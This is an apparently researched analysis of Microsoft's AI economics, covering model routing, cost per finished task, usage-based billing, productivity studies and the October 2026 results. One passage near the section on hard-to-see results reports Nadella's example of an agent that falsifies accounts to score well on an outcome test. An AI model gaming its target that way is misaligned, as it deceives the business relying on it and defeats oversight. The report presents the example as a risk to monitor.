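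In the October figures, Fusion seems to have saved money mainly by using fewer tokens rather than cheaper ones. It used 7.2 million tokens a task, about half as many as Claude Code with Opus 5.5, at about half the cost. Both therefore paid an average of roughly 78 cents per million tokens, a low price because agents reread a lot of saved text at a discount. The two systems may, however, have used different mixes of new and saved text. *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* (Kristensen and Klicius, 2026) gives GitHub's explanation of why shorter outputs can make a task more expensive. For example, an agent that receives a shortened error report may have to rerun the whole test to find what was cut.

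Routing is harder in long conversations, because a model that has already read the conversation can often reuse that work cheaply, while a different model has to read it all from the beginning. GitHub recommended its early version mainly for tasks that a developer could describe in a single request, and said it planned to work on longer sessions next.

### Who keeps the saving?

Most of the saving from Fusion goes to the customer. GitHub charges the standard rate for each model Fusion uses, with a temporary 30% discount for paid plans, so a task that needs half the tokens costs about half as much. Nadella presents this as a way to make Anthropic and OpenAI compete "not once a quarter, but for every task", which could eventually push their prices down too.

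Microsoft gives up some revenue on each task but may gain by using its own models. GitHub added MAI-Code-2 to Fusion's standard setting in November, and Microsoft doesn't have to pay another developer when the router picks that model. This gives Microsoft a reason to favour its own models even where a competitor's would do slightly better. Customers have some protection, because administrators can see which models Fusion uses and switch off any they don't want. Customers can also switch to a competing system such as Devin Fusion, which scored two points higher than Microsoft's in the October test, at $8.00 a task.

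Savings on chips and throughput go to Microsoft first. An Azure customer who pays a fixed price per token pays the same whether the token comes from an old GPU or a new Maia chip. The 84% reduction in GPU costs in PowerPoint lowers Microsoft's costs but does not itself lower the price of a subscription. Nadella says cheaper MAI models are meant to "transfer those cost benefits to customers", and that each new model adds to what a subscription includes.

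When demand exceeded supply in the September quarter, Microsoft's engineers freed GPU capacity, the company sold it through Foundry, and revenue per token rose. For example, if efficiency gains let Microsoft process 30% more tokens on the same machines while average revenue per token rose by 10%, revenue would rise by 43%, with almost no increase in the cost of the machines. Hood attributed the higher revenue per token to strong new models on which Microsoft earned good margins, and has said that the mix of models affects the average. Customers may have moved to better, more expensive models, so the increase doesn't prove that Microsoft raised its prices. But Hood also said that profit margins on individual products had improved, mostly in Azure, which means that Microsoft kept at least part of what it saved.

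This is unsurprising, because Microsoft has more demand than capacity. Once supply catches up, competition should push it to pass on more of the savings, especially for models that customers can also rent from other clouds.

### Why cheaper tokens can raise total spending

A customer's bill is the price per token times the number of tokens used. If the price halves, the bill stays the same when use doubles and rises by 50% when use triples. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal because people would find so many new uses for the engines.

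AI is a good candidate for the same effect. A person can read only so many answers in a day, but a company can give agents almost unlimited work if each task is cheap enough. A bank that has an agent review its 500 largest loans at $5 each spends $2,500. If the price falls to $1, reviewing all 20,000 of its loans may become worthwhile, and the bill rises to $20,000. The bank may be much better off if the extra reviews find enough bad loans, but otherwise it will have wasted more money.

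Use of Microsoft's services is growing fast. The number of Foundry customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year quadrupled in the year to July. By October, use of credits for GitHub's agent features had more than doubled since GitHub began charging by usage that summer. Neither figure isolates the effect of price, because agents also became more capable over the same period, which alone would lead people to use them more.

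Efficiency hasn't reduced Microsoft's own spending either. Hood says each dollar of capital expenditure can now support more revenue, which makes further spending more attractive. She expects the company's spending on CPUs and GPUs to accelerate in the first half of 2027.

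## What does the letter ask of businesses that adopt AI?

In the passages the press has quoted, Nadella does not directly ask customers to do anything. In his sentence about tokens and outcomes, as printed by Times of Oman, he predicts how they will behave. But a company that expects its competitors to judge AI spending by results has reason to do the same, and Nadella explicitly gave that advice on other occasions in 2026.

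A company can measure how much AI it uses by counting tokens or the employees who open Copilot each day. To judge the spending, it also needs to know how much work was finished, how well it was done, and what each finished piece cost.

### The cost of a finished task

The price of an attempt leaves out the cost of failures, which somebody has to correct or do again. If an attempt costs *a*, a share *f* of attempts fail, and putting a failure right costs *r* on average, the expected cost of a finished task is

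*a* + *fr*.

Nadella gives no formula, but the simplest way to put numbers on his idea is to compare models by cost per task and failure rate. In an invented example, model A costs $0.40 per task and fails 5% of the time, while model B costs $0.05 and fails 20% of the time.

| | Price of an attempt | Failure rate | Cost per finished task if a failure costs $3 to fix | Cost per finished task if a failure costs $1 to fix |
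|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $0.40 | 5% | $0.55 | $0.45 |
| Model B | $0.05 | 20% | $0.65 | $0.25 |

Model A costs eight times as much per attempt as Model B, but it is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than about $2.33. That threshold is the extra 35 cents per attempt divided by the 15-percentage-point reduction in the failure rate ($0.35 / 0.15). If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, $2.33 pays for three and a half minutes of work. A company might use B to sort emails, where a colleague can forward a misdirected message in seconds, and A to process invoices, where fixing a mistake takes phone calls.

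The result depends heavily on *r*, which most companies know only roughly. It also assumes that a person fixes every failure. If software can detect failures at no cost, as automated tests sometimes can with code, the company could run B again instead. If failures were independent, B would then cost about six cents per finished task. But they often aren't, because a model that misreads an unusual invoice once will probably misread it again.

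### How much intelligence is a task worth?

In his December essay, Nadella uses a framework from the economist George Stigler, who in 1961 asked how long a buyer should keep looking for a better price. Suppose shops charge anything from $100 to $200 for the same camera, with every price equally likely. A buyer who asks one shop expects to pay $150. Asking a second lowers the expected best price to about $133, a third to $125 and a fourth to $120. If each visit costs $7 in time and travel, the third is worthwhile because it saves about $8, but the fourth saves only $5. If prices ranged from $100 to $300, every saving would double, so the fourth visit would be worthwhile too.

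Nadella wants companies to buy intelligence in the same way, paying for a stronger model only when the improvement is worth more than its extra cost. In the earlier example, moving from B to A costs 35 cents more and saves 15% of the cost of a failure. That saving is 45 cents when a failure costs $3, which justifies choosing A, but only 15 cents when a failure costs $1, which doesn't. Stigler's rule therefore leads to the same choice as comparing the cost of a finished task.

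Nadella claims that for many well-defined business tasks, the return on a stronger model is already small. He writes that a company doesn't need a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis to automate a routine workflow, and that a very capable but unaligned model may even add risk. A small decision model, such as Microsoft's Decision-1.1, is enough for many such tasks and can also determine when to call a larger model.

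Nadella's main example is a system that Unilever built with Microsoft to process trade claims, which are typically retailers' claims for money a manufacturer owes them for promotions. Unilever started with a leading model, wrote a test, and collected claims data and records of the system's work. It then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on the test "at a fraction of the cost". Nadella doesn't give the fraction or the scores. He had said on the October earnings call that Unilever's replacement was an MAI model, so the company may have tried more than one replacement.

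Nadella recommends that other companies work in the same order. A company should choose an outcome, try the most capable model it has, and write tests based on business results. After that, it should look for a cheaper model, send hard cases to strong models and easy ones to small models, and keep measuring. Starting with an expensive model is sensible because it shows whether the task is possible. If a company started with a weak model and failed, it wouldn't know whether the cause was the model, the instructions or missing data.

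The claim about small returns is much weaker for long tasks. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 37% of tasks correctly. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90%, more than twice as many. Nadella limits his claim to well-defined and everyday work, but companies increasingly want agents for long jobs, where a stronger model may be worth a lot.

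He also wants companies to reconsider work they designed around the limits of human time. Estrada (2026) quotes him in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has an AI question* as saying that as intelligence gets cheaper, "work that was never worth doing starts to pay for itself". The bank that extends its reviews to all 20,000 loans is an example. A company has no old cost to compare with the AI bill for such new work, so it has to estimate what the work is worth.

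### Private tests

Nadella has recommended private tests since at least June. He told Latent Space that public tests have become less useful to customers because they "all can be maxed". A developer can train a model to do well on a test that everyone knows. He told Stratechery that private tests may be the most important intellectual property a company creates, and that they should keep changing because current failures show what the next test needs to cover.

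Writing a useful test takes more work than this suggests. If a model fails 20 of 100 test tasks, its true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%. A company would need to try each model on about 2,200 tasks to have a good chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 7% one. If a large company runs a million tasks a year and each failure costs $3, that difference is worth $60,000 a year, which is a good reason to run the test.

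A small company may not have enough tasks to recover the cost of running tests and tuning a cheaper model. If it spends $50,000 and saves 20 cents a task (the gap between A and B when failures cost $1), it needs 250,000 tasks to break even. Unilever can reach that volume, but a regional law firm probably can't, and would do better to buy a finished product and check a sample of its work.

Lockwood doubts a larger claim in Nadella's June essay, that the real opportunity is building a learning loop on top of the models. He finds it unclear whether this loop is a product, a framework or a process, and how it would set one organisation apart from another. If every insurer builds a similar loop from similar insurance claims, they may all get better without any gaining an advantage, though each would still have reason to build one to avoid falling behind.

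### Replaceable models and ownership

In September Nadella discussed control at greater length on the All-In podcast, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation. He advised companies to use every model and stay independent of each one. He also returned to his June test of whether a company can replace the underlying model, this time judging by whether the company's scores on its own evaluations collapse.

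A fair version of this trial allows for some adjustment, because developers write instructions to suit a particular model and a replacement will often do worse on the first day. The company needs to know how long it takes to recover the old score and what that costs. If its system recovers in a week, the company can credibly threaten to leave when the supplier raises prices. In the December essay, as Estrada quotes it, Nadella framed the test in economic terms, asking whether a company can swap models to get a better or cheaper result.

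He also said that data generated when a customer uses AI must belong to that customer. He asked listeners to imagine buying a database and then learning that the seller owned everything they put in it and that it would disappear when the licence ended. He thinks many companies using AI face something similar. This comparison fits some data better than others. A company normally keeps the documents it gives a model, but it may lose the memory an assistant has built up about its staff and projects, or a tuned model that runs only on the supplier's machines. Before signing, a customer should ask what it can take away, in what format, and whether another system can use it.

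Nadella wants the industry to agree on standards that would make this easier. He asked, for example, why different families of models can't share a key-value cache, where a model stores its intermediate calculations on text it has already read. The obstacle is partly technical, because each family represents text with its own internal numbers, which models from other families generally can't use. Plain records of tasks, instructions and corrections are much easier to move.

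Microsoft expects to gain customers from these concerns. In July, according to CRN, Nadella predicted that more AI users would choose suppliers that could prove they don't use a company's knowledge to benefit themselves. Others with a commercial interest give similar warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, described business customers as privately "livid" with their AI suppliers. Palantir's main product, which is called Foundry like Microsoft's, lets customers use any model without exposing their proprietary data.

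### Who pays for seats and who pays for usage?

On the October call, Nadella told investors that Microsoft is moving from charging only for seats to charging for both seats and usage. The IT department typically pays for the seats, which give every employee the same everyday assistant. When agents take on more valuable work, the department that wants the work pays for the agents' usage. The number of Copilot customers actively using credits this way rose by more than 75% in three months, although Microsoft didn't give the starting number.

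Usage-based billing transfers the cost of heavy use from Microsoft to the customer, who then has to decide whether the work is worth it.

Microsoft charges for the credits an agent uses whether or not the work succeeds, so Nadella is too generous when he describes the new arrangement as "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". An agent that fails and tries again costs more than one that succeeds the first time. Spending is tied to value only if the customer measures results and stops paying for agents that don't produce them. In June, Nadella made the more careful claim that customers won't use up their credits or seats if they get no value from them.

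Another invented example illustrates the budgeting problem. A company pays $20,000 a month for 1,000 seats, a cost it knows in advance. Its claims department also runs agents on 40,000 tasks a month at 25 cents each, which costs $10,000. In March a storm doubles the number of claims, and the agents' bill rises to $20,000. In June the number of claims is normal, but the bill is again $20,000 because a software update makes the agents read every document twice. The finance department can't see from the total that March was good value and June was waste, but it can from the cost per finished claim, which stayed at 25 cents in March and doubled to 50 cents in June.

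A spending cap would have limited the damage in June, but it would also have stopped the agents halfway through the storm. A better arrangement is a warning when the cost per task rises, with a high cap as a last resort. Estrada says monitoring token use across teams has become a priority for finance chiefs this year, but thinks it matters more whether that use produces measurable business value.

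Splitting the bill can also distort decisions. A task that an employee does through a subscription appears free to the claims department, while the same task done by an agent comes out of its budget. Managers may then keep staff on work that an agent could do more cheaply, or press the IT department to buy a more expensive subscription that includes that work. The company should compare the full cost of doing the task each way.

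Nadella warned on the call against customers buying too much of one thing and feeling that they are "token maxing", or using tokens for the sake of it. Companies can also buy too many seats. A seat that costs $20 a month works out at 10 cents a task for someone who does 200 tasks a month and $4 a task for someone who does five. A company that buys seats for everyone should expect the cost per task to vary widely and reassign seats that nobody uses.

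Nadella and Hood both expect usage-based billing to spread more slowly outside programming. Nadella explained that people who write code are already used to paying as they go. They can also run a program to see whether it works, which makes the cost of a finished task easier to calculate than for a strategy memo, for example.

### When results are hard to see

The formula for the cost of a finished task holds only if somebody notices every failure. Suppose staff notice three-quarters of failures and fix them for $1 each, while the rest reach customers and cost $10 each. In the earlier example, B's cost per finished task would rise from $0.25 to $0.70 and A's from $0.45 to about $0.56, making A the cheaper model. A company that counted only the failures it noticed would still choose B and would not learn why complaints had increased.

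Checking more carefully also costs money. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends 30 seconds on each result, that adds 33 cents per task, nearly as much as using A costs. The check costs the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it may affect whether AI is worth using for the task at all. Many companies will do better to check a random sample thoroughly than to glance at every result.

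An agent can also hit its target without achieving the intended result. In an example Nadella gave in September, an agent told to improve a company's working capital (the money tied up in its daily operations) might falsify the accounts and get full marks on a simple test of outcomes. He recommends continuous monitoring, records that an auditor can follow, and independent testing. In the formula, *f* therefore has to include false successes, which are the hardest failures to count.

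If a company introduces an agent, rewrites its procedures and trains its staff in the same quarter, any of the three could explain a real improvement such as faster claims processing. Following Nadella's advice to redesign the whole workflow makes the cause harder to identify, because more things change at once. The company could give the new system to some teams, preferably chosen at random, a few months before the others, and compare finished claims, later corrections and total costs.

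### What have companies gained so far?

Several researchers have made such comparisons, although most of their results come from older tools than today's. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, by Britain's Government Digital Service (2025), describes one of the largest trials of Copilot itself, and one of the least rigorous. In it, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot for three months at the end of 2024 and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That time would be worth far more than the price of a seat, but the trial had no control group to check their estimates against.

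*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), a smaller British study, covered 1,000 licences over the same months. Although 72% of users were satisfied, it found no robust evidence that time savings were making the department more productive. In a small set of observed tasks, people with Copilot made slides faster but to a lower standard, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

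The best-designed study of office work is Dillon and colleagues' *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Three of its four authors worked at Microsoft, so it isn't independent, but they randomly assigned Copilot to half of about 6,000 workers and measured their activity from software records. Over six months, workers with access spent about 1.4 fewer hours a week on email than those without it, and the reduction was about three hours among those who used the tool. Time in meetings didn't change significantly, which the paper attributes to the need for colleagues to change their habits together.

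Saving an employee an hour on email doesn't by itself benefit the employer. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Employers may still have benefited from better or additional work, which pay and hours don't directly measure.

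Users can misjudge how much time AI saves them, and the clearest evidence comes from programming. METR, an American research organisation, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. It reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) that AI made them 19% slower, while they believed it had made them 20% faster. The 19% figure is now out of date. In February 2026 METR estimated that developers from the first study took 18% less time with newer tools, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers had by then become unwilling to do some tasks without AI, so the later trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most.

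*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their companies' use of AI. About 70% of the companies used it, but more than 80% reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their answers are estimates too, and those about the past cover years when most companies were using chatbots rather than agents.

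These studies support Nadella's advice more than they support his product. Companies can buy a lot of AI, and employees can like it, without any visible change in results. But the studies don't show that Copilot is a bad purchase. If a seat costs $20 a month and an employee's time costs $40 an hour, half an hour of useful extra work a month pays for the seat. No survey of company productivity could reliably detect such a small gain. Agents that cost thousands of dollars have to achieve much more, and none of these studies measured what such an agent costs per completed task.

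### Independence from a model, but not from Microsoft

Nadella advises businesses to keep models replaceable, and Microsoft is designing its products so that a customer can change the model without rebuilding everything around it. This reduces dependence on any one model but can increase dependence on Microsoft. If Microsoft supplies the harness, the context and the memory, the customer has more invested in Microsoft than in any model.

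In *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, Hunt (2026) finds Nadella's argument strong but convenient for Microsoft, as critics of the June essay did. A customer can apply Nadella's own test to Microsoft by asking how long it would take to run an important agent on another cloud, and what would happen to the agent's results, permissions and memory.

Some precautions cost little, such as storing tests and records of agents' work in ordinary files outside Foundry, and writing down business rules instead of leaving them in a product's settings. Full independence costs far more because it means maintaining a second system that the company may never need. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on Microsoft's AI services and sees a one-in-five chance of a 30% price rise. The expected loss is $12,000 a year, so spending $40,000 a year to be ready to leave would be poor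 value on price alone. A hospital that couldn't function during a long outage might still think it worth paying.

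## Is the spending paying off, and how do commentators read the strategy?

Microsoft published its results for July to September 2026 on 28 October, a week after the letter. Sales and profit beat analysts' forecasts, and Azure grew faster than Microsoft had expected. But free cash flow fell by more than 25% as the company paid for new machines, and a large part of the growth came from one customer, OpenAI.

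### The October results

In the table below, operating income for 2025 comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Revenue and free cash flow for 2025 come from VectorShift, a software company that summarises earnings calls, and Azure's 2025 revenue is calculated from its growth rate. The other figures are Microsoft's.

| Measure | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change |
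|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $77.7 billion | $92.3 billion | up 19% |
| Azure revenue | about $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | up 48% |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | $49.1 billion | $63.9 billion | up 30% |
| Microsoft Cloud gross margin | 68% | 66% | down 2 points |
| Operating income | $38.0 billion | $45.9 billion | up 21% |
| Free cash flow | $25.7 billion | $18.6 billion | down 28% |
| Contracted future revenue | $392 billion | $677 billion | up 73% |

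In July Microsoft had forecast that Azure would grow about 45%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Azure brought in about $850 million more than the $32.32 billion analysts had expected, according to Wheatley's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026). Hood credited Foundry, whose revenue more than tripled, and better use of CPUs. Microsoft gave no dollar figure for Foundry, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $10.8 billion increase in Azure's revenue came from AI rather than ordinary computing.

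Operating income rose 21%, faster than revenue, mainly because operating expenses, such as research, sales and administration, rose only 6%. If those expenses had grown as fast as revenue, operating income would have risen by about 16%. Cheaper AI was not the main reason, since gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering the products, rose 17%, more slowly than revenue. For the last quarter of 2026, Hood expects direct costs to rise 26–27% while revenue grows 18–19%, and the operating margin to slip a little.

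The cloud's gross margin fell, but Microsoft could still be getting more efficient, as Nadella claims. Hood attributes the fall to Azure, which is less profitable than Microsoft's other cloud products and now makes up 52% of cloud revenue, up from 46% a year earlier. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's margin, but an example with invented margins shows that her explanation is arithmetically possible. If Azure's margin had risen from 50% to 51% while the other products stayed at 83%, the average would still have fallen from 68% to 66%. In dollars, the cloud's gross profit rose by about a quarter.

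Results were weaker in some of Microsoft's older businesses. Hood reported poor "sales execution" in Microsoft 365 E3, a long-established bundle of office software, and in products sold separately. Paid business seats for Microsoft 365 grew just 5%, while revenue grew 18% after adjusting for an unusual item the year before. Revenue per seat therefore rose roughly 12%, partly because Microsoft counts GitHub Copilot usage in the same line. Hood expects some improvement in E3. She may be right that the problem is selling, but most large employers already have this software, and a company that plans to hand work to agents has less reason to buy more seats.

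Revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22%. Nadella blamed PC prices, which have risen with the cost of memory and storage. Companies building AI data centres are among the biggest buyers of memory, so construction by Microsoft and its competitors is probably reducing Windows sales.

Microsoft also gave no new count of Copilot seats. It had reported 30 million in July, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). When an analyst asked about the omission, Hood said the company had talked about revenue and usage instead. Daily Copilot users rose by nearly 50% in three months, and Volkswagen announced plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. Companies tend to publish favourable numbers, so the missing count may mean that seat sales slowed. It may also reflect the move towards charging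 for usage, which makes seats a less complete measure.

### Contracts and cash

Bookings, the value of contracts that business customers sign in a quarter, fell 12% from a year earlier, when OpenAI's commitments to Azure had helped push them up 112%. They are still about 87% higher than in the same quarter of 2024. A few huge deals now move bookings so much that Hood told analysts not to judge ordinary sales by them.

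Microsoft's commercial remaining performance obligation is the value of what business customers have agreed to buy but Microsoft hasn't yet delivered. It rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December, after OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By March it had reached only $627 billion, so most of the 73% increase happened in one quarter and came from one customer. Microsoft's next results will be compared with the $625 billion, and even $700 billion would be a rise of just 12%.

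The part of these contracts due within a year is a better guide to demand than the rest. Microsoft expects to deliver about 30% of the $677 billion, or roughly $200 billion, in that time. This part grew 29%, about as fast as cloud revenue, while the part due later nearly doubled. The later part is less certain because a contract for 2031, for example, depends on the customer still being able to pay then and on Microsoft having the capacity to deliver.

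Microsoft's operations generated $58 billion in cash in the quarter, up 29%. It spent $39.4 billion on property and equipment, which left free cash flow of $18.6 billion. VectorShift's figures imply that this spending was about $19.4 billion the year before, so it has roughly doubled. Microsoft also began finance leases worth $7.4 billion, which don't reduce free cash flow when they start. If it had bought those assets outright, it would have had about $11 billion left, only slightly more than the $10.2 billion it paid shareholders through dividends and buybacks.

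Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive in FY27 and said the company hadn't yet turned to the debt markets. But she said it would raise outside funding when the terms were attractive. Microsoft would have had much less reason to consider this when its spending was half as high.

### Why one quarter can't show the return on this year's machines

In the year to September, Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $156 billion. Its quarterly operating income is now $8 billion higher than a year ago, or $32 billion at an annual rate. These figures are a poor guide to the return on the spending, even though they imply an excellent 20%. Some of the extra profit came from customers spending more per office seat and from machines that Microsoft already owned. Many of the machines it bought this year have barely started work, and some were still waiting to be installed.

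Profit also reflects very little of what the new machines cost. Microsoft bought about $34 billion of chips and other short-lived assets in the latest quarter. Spread over six years, that is $1.4 billion a quarter once they are running. If Microsoft keeps buying at this rate, a year of purchases will add nearly $6 billion to quarterly costs, an eighth of the latest operating income, less whatever it saves by retiring old machines. Free cash flow, by contrast, deducts the whole price when Microsoft pays, even though customers will use the equipment for years, so a company making good investments could report weak free cash flow for a long time.

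The hardest thing to know is how long a chip stays valuable. Suppose a batch of machines costs $10 billion and earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs. If customers want them for six years, the return is about 13% a year. If better chips make the machines worthless after four years, Microsoft just gets its money back. The first year's results would be the same in both cases.

The October figures show real demand for Microsoft's capacity at today's prices. Azure at least met its forecast, and Hood is finding buyers for CPU time that had been going unused. She also says margins improved within Azure. Most of the remaining doubt is about how long demand will last and how high prices will stay.

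Outsiders would learn more if Microsoft published the profit from its machines, grouped by the year it bought them. Its new accounts give Azure's revenue in dollars but report profit for only two divisions, down from the three that Wheatley notes had been in place for 11 years. Azure now shares a division with Microsoft 365, so investors can't see its profit separately. Hood says the company changed its divisions because its products have become more integrated. When Adam Wood of Morgan Stanley asked whether returns would come from cheaper computing or from selling customers more services on top of it, Nadella answered "all of the above". If he is right, the return on a GPU includes profit from other services its user rents, such as a database, and even Microsoft might find that hard to calculate.

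According to Stanciuc, Nadella told CNN in July that he wouldn't call the AI boom a bubble but that it would end badly unless AI raised economic output. Azure's growth measures customers' spending and doesn't show whether they gain from it. Most of the executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* had seen no effect on productivity.

### How much of this depends on OpenAI?

On the October call, Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs attributed 11% of Microsoft's revenue to OpenAI, and the quarterly filing supports that figure. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the filing records $10 billion from OpenAI, more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

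OpenAI accounts for a rising share of Microsoft's revenue. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in FY26, which was 7% of its revenue and an average of $6 billion a quarter. OpenAI's payments were probably below that average a year ago, so their growth accounts for at least $4 billion of the $14.6 billion increase in Microsoft's quarterly revenue since then. The effect on Azure could be larger. If OpenAI paid $5 billion in the 2025 quarter, and Microsoft counted all its payments as Azure revenue, the rest of Azure grew by about 33%, which is still fast but well below the 48% for Azure as a whole.

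Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI far more than the company as a whole does. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an estimate of about 70%. Figures in 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, give a similar share. Nadella had said that AI sales in the quarter to March were running at $37 billion a year, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of that. The exact share is uncertain because the two numbers cover different periods and Microsoft didn't update the AI total in July.

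This estimate can be true alongside Microsoft's statement in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than the leading model developers. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is only 11% of the $214.4 billion that Microsoft Cloud earned in FY26, because most of what the cloud sells has little to do with AI. The 90% figure should ease worries about whether the cloud business will survive, but it is a much poorer guide to who is paying for the AI capacity that Microsoft is now building.

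At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, about what it pays in an average quarter. Large customers often pay weeks or months after being billed, so the debt isn't a sign of trouble by itself. Prior adds that Microsoft doesn't say how much profit it makes on OpenAI's business, which matters because very large buyers usually get low prices.

Most of the money for these payments must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, although sceptics sometimes describe it as Microsoft's own money coming back. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes a filing showing that Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI in total and had paid $11.6 billion of it by September 2025. OpenAI then spent about twice that with Microsoft in a single year. This income is vulnerable mainly because OpenAI has been making heavy losses and needs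 its other investors to stay patient.

OpenAI also has more freedom to buy elsewhere. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) describes its relationship with Microsoft as now less exclusive, though still very close financially. Anthropic is becoming a large customer too. According to the prospectus it published in October before selling shares to the public, it has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages almost $7 billion a year. This commitment would make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI but leave it exposed to the fortunes of the same small industry.

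### Profits from owning part of the customers

Microsoft also accounts for its stake in OpenAI under the equity method, which means it adds its share of OpenAI's profit or loss to its own. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025. Dividing that by Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% gives the $11.5 billion quarterly loss for OpenAI in Windows Central's headline. But the $3.1 billion includes a tax benefit. The charge before tax was $4.1 billion, which would imply an OpenAI loss of about $15 billion.

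The table shows how much the stake has changed Microsoft's profits. The figures for April to June 2026 come from Telecompaper's *Microsoft beats Q4 outlook with revenues up 18%* and Webrazzi's *Microsoft, Anthropic yatırımından 3,2 milyar dolarlık kazanç elde etti* (2026), a Turkish report.

| Quarter | Reported net income | Effect of the OpenAI stake | Net income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $27.7 billion | −$3.1 billion | $30.8 billion |
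| October–December 2025 | $38.5 billion | +$7.6 billion | $30.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.8 billion | almost none | $31.8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $35.8 billion | +$0.5 billion | $35.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $36.6 billion | +$0.2 billion | $36.4 billion |

Reported net income rose 32% in the latest quarter, partly because the loss on OpenAI had depressed the figure a year earlier. Excluding the OpenAI stake, net income rose 18%.

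The last column still includes Microsoft's gain on its Anthropic stake, which was $3.2 billion in the June quarter. This was a paper gain, meaning the stake rose in value but Microsoft hadn't sold it. Microsoft said its net income excluding OpenAI rose 22% that quarter. If the Anthropic gain is also excluded, the rise was about 11–13%, depending on whether the $3.2 billion is before or after tax. Operating income excludes both stakes but includes what OpenAI and Anthropic pay Microsoft as customers.

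### What did commentators make of it?

Press coverage of the letter was thin and mostly descriptive. Open Magazine explained inference and the "cost-to-outcome" idea to general readers, and Times of Oman printed the agency report with quotations from Nadella and the company's results. None of the seven analysts who questioned Nadella and Hood a week later mentioned the letter. The more critical commentary is about Microsoft's results, its dealings with AI developers, and the essays Nadella wrote in June and December.

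Several investment analysts think Microsoft is spending carefully and that the spending has begun to pay off. On the October call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein praised the company's execution. Karl Keirstead of UBS, discussing the forecast of 49–50% growth for Azure, was struck by "how good that number seems". Analysts are usually polite on these calls, but investors were pleased too. Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% soon after the results and about 4% later that evening. Huamani reported that they had risen nearly 3%, to $402, after the July results. They have since traded at about $524. Meta's shares fell in October when it raised its spending plans and reported negative free cash flow. Investors seem willing to accept very high spending as long as growth and cash flow keep up with it.

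Microsoft's apparent restraint was partly unintended, because late deliveries held spending down. Nadella's habit of turning down business is better evidence of discipline. Millward reported that in October 2025 Nadella told analysts that demand for computing alone was "not a long-term business we want to be in", and that each time Microsoft said no to some of it, "the day after, I feel better". But Microsoft announced OpenAI's $250 billion commitment that same month, so it still relies on one enormous buyer.

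Others think Microsoft is mainly defending itself against OpenAI and Anthropic, which are its customers and suppliers but also sell AI directly to businesses. 卜 read Nadella's June interview this way, arguing that Microsoft trains MAI models to regain control over the technology beneath its products after relying too heavily on OpenAI, while keeping its rights to OpenAI's work. This reading fits well with Sunil's report that Microsoft teaches its sales staff how to steer customers towards its own products.

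The October results show the limits of the defence. MAI models can replace OpenAI as a supplier, for instance by answering Copilot questions that an OpenAI model used to answer, but they can't replace the $10 billion that came from OpenAI as a customer. If MAI became good enough to take a lot of business from OpenAI, it could even make OpenAI less able to pay for the computing it has ordered. Borges raised the tension between MAI's progress and the 11%. Nadella replied that companies would move back and forth between leading models, cheaper mixtures and models of their own, and that Microsoft wanted to offer all three. He said he was thrilled with OpenAI's progress, but didn't say whether he expected Microsoft to depend less on OpenAI.

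Nadella's December case for cheaper models has drawn the narrower suspicion that it suits Microsoft as the seller of Copilot. Hunt is right about that, because Copilot subscriptions have a flat price and Microsoft keeps the savings from using cheaper models. In Foundry, however, strong, expensive models have raised Microsoft's revenue per token. If every Foundry customer followed Nadella's advice, Microsoft might well lose revenue in the short run. That makes the advice harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, although Microsoft would recover some of the loss when customers chose an MAI model.

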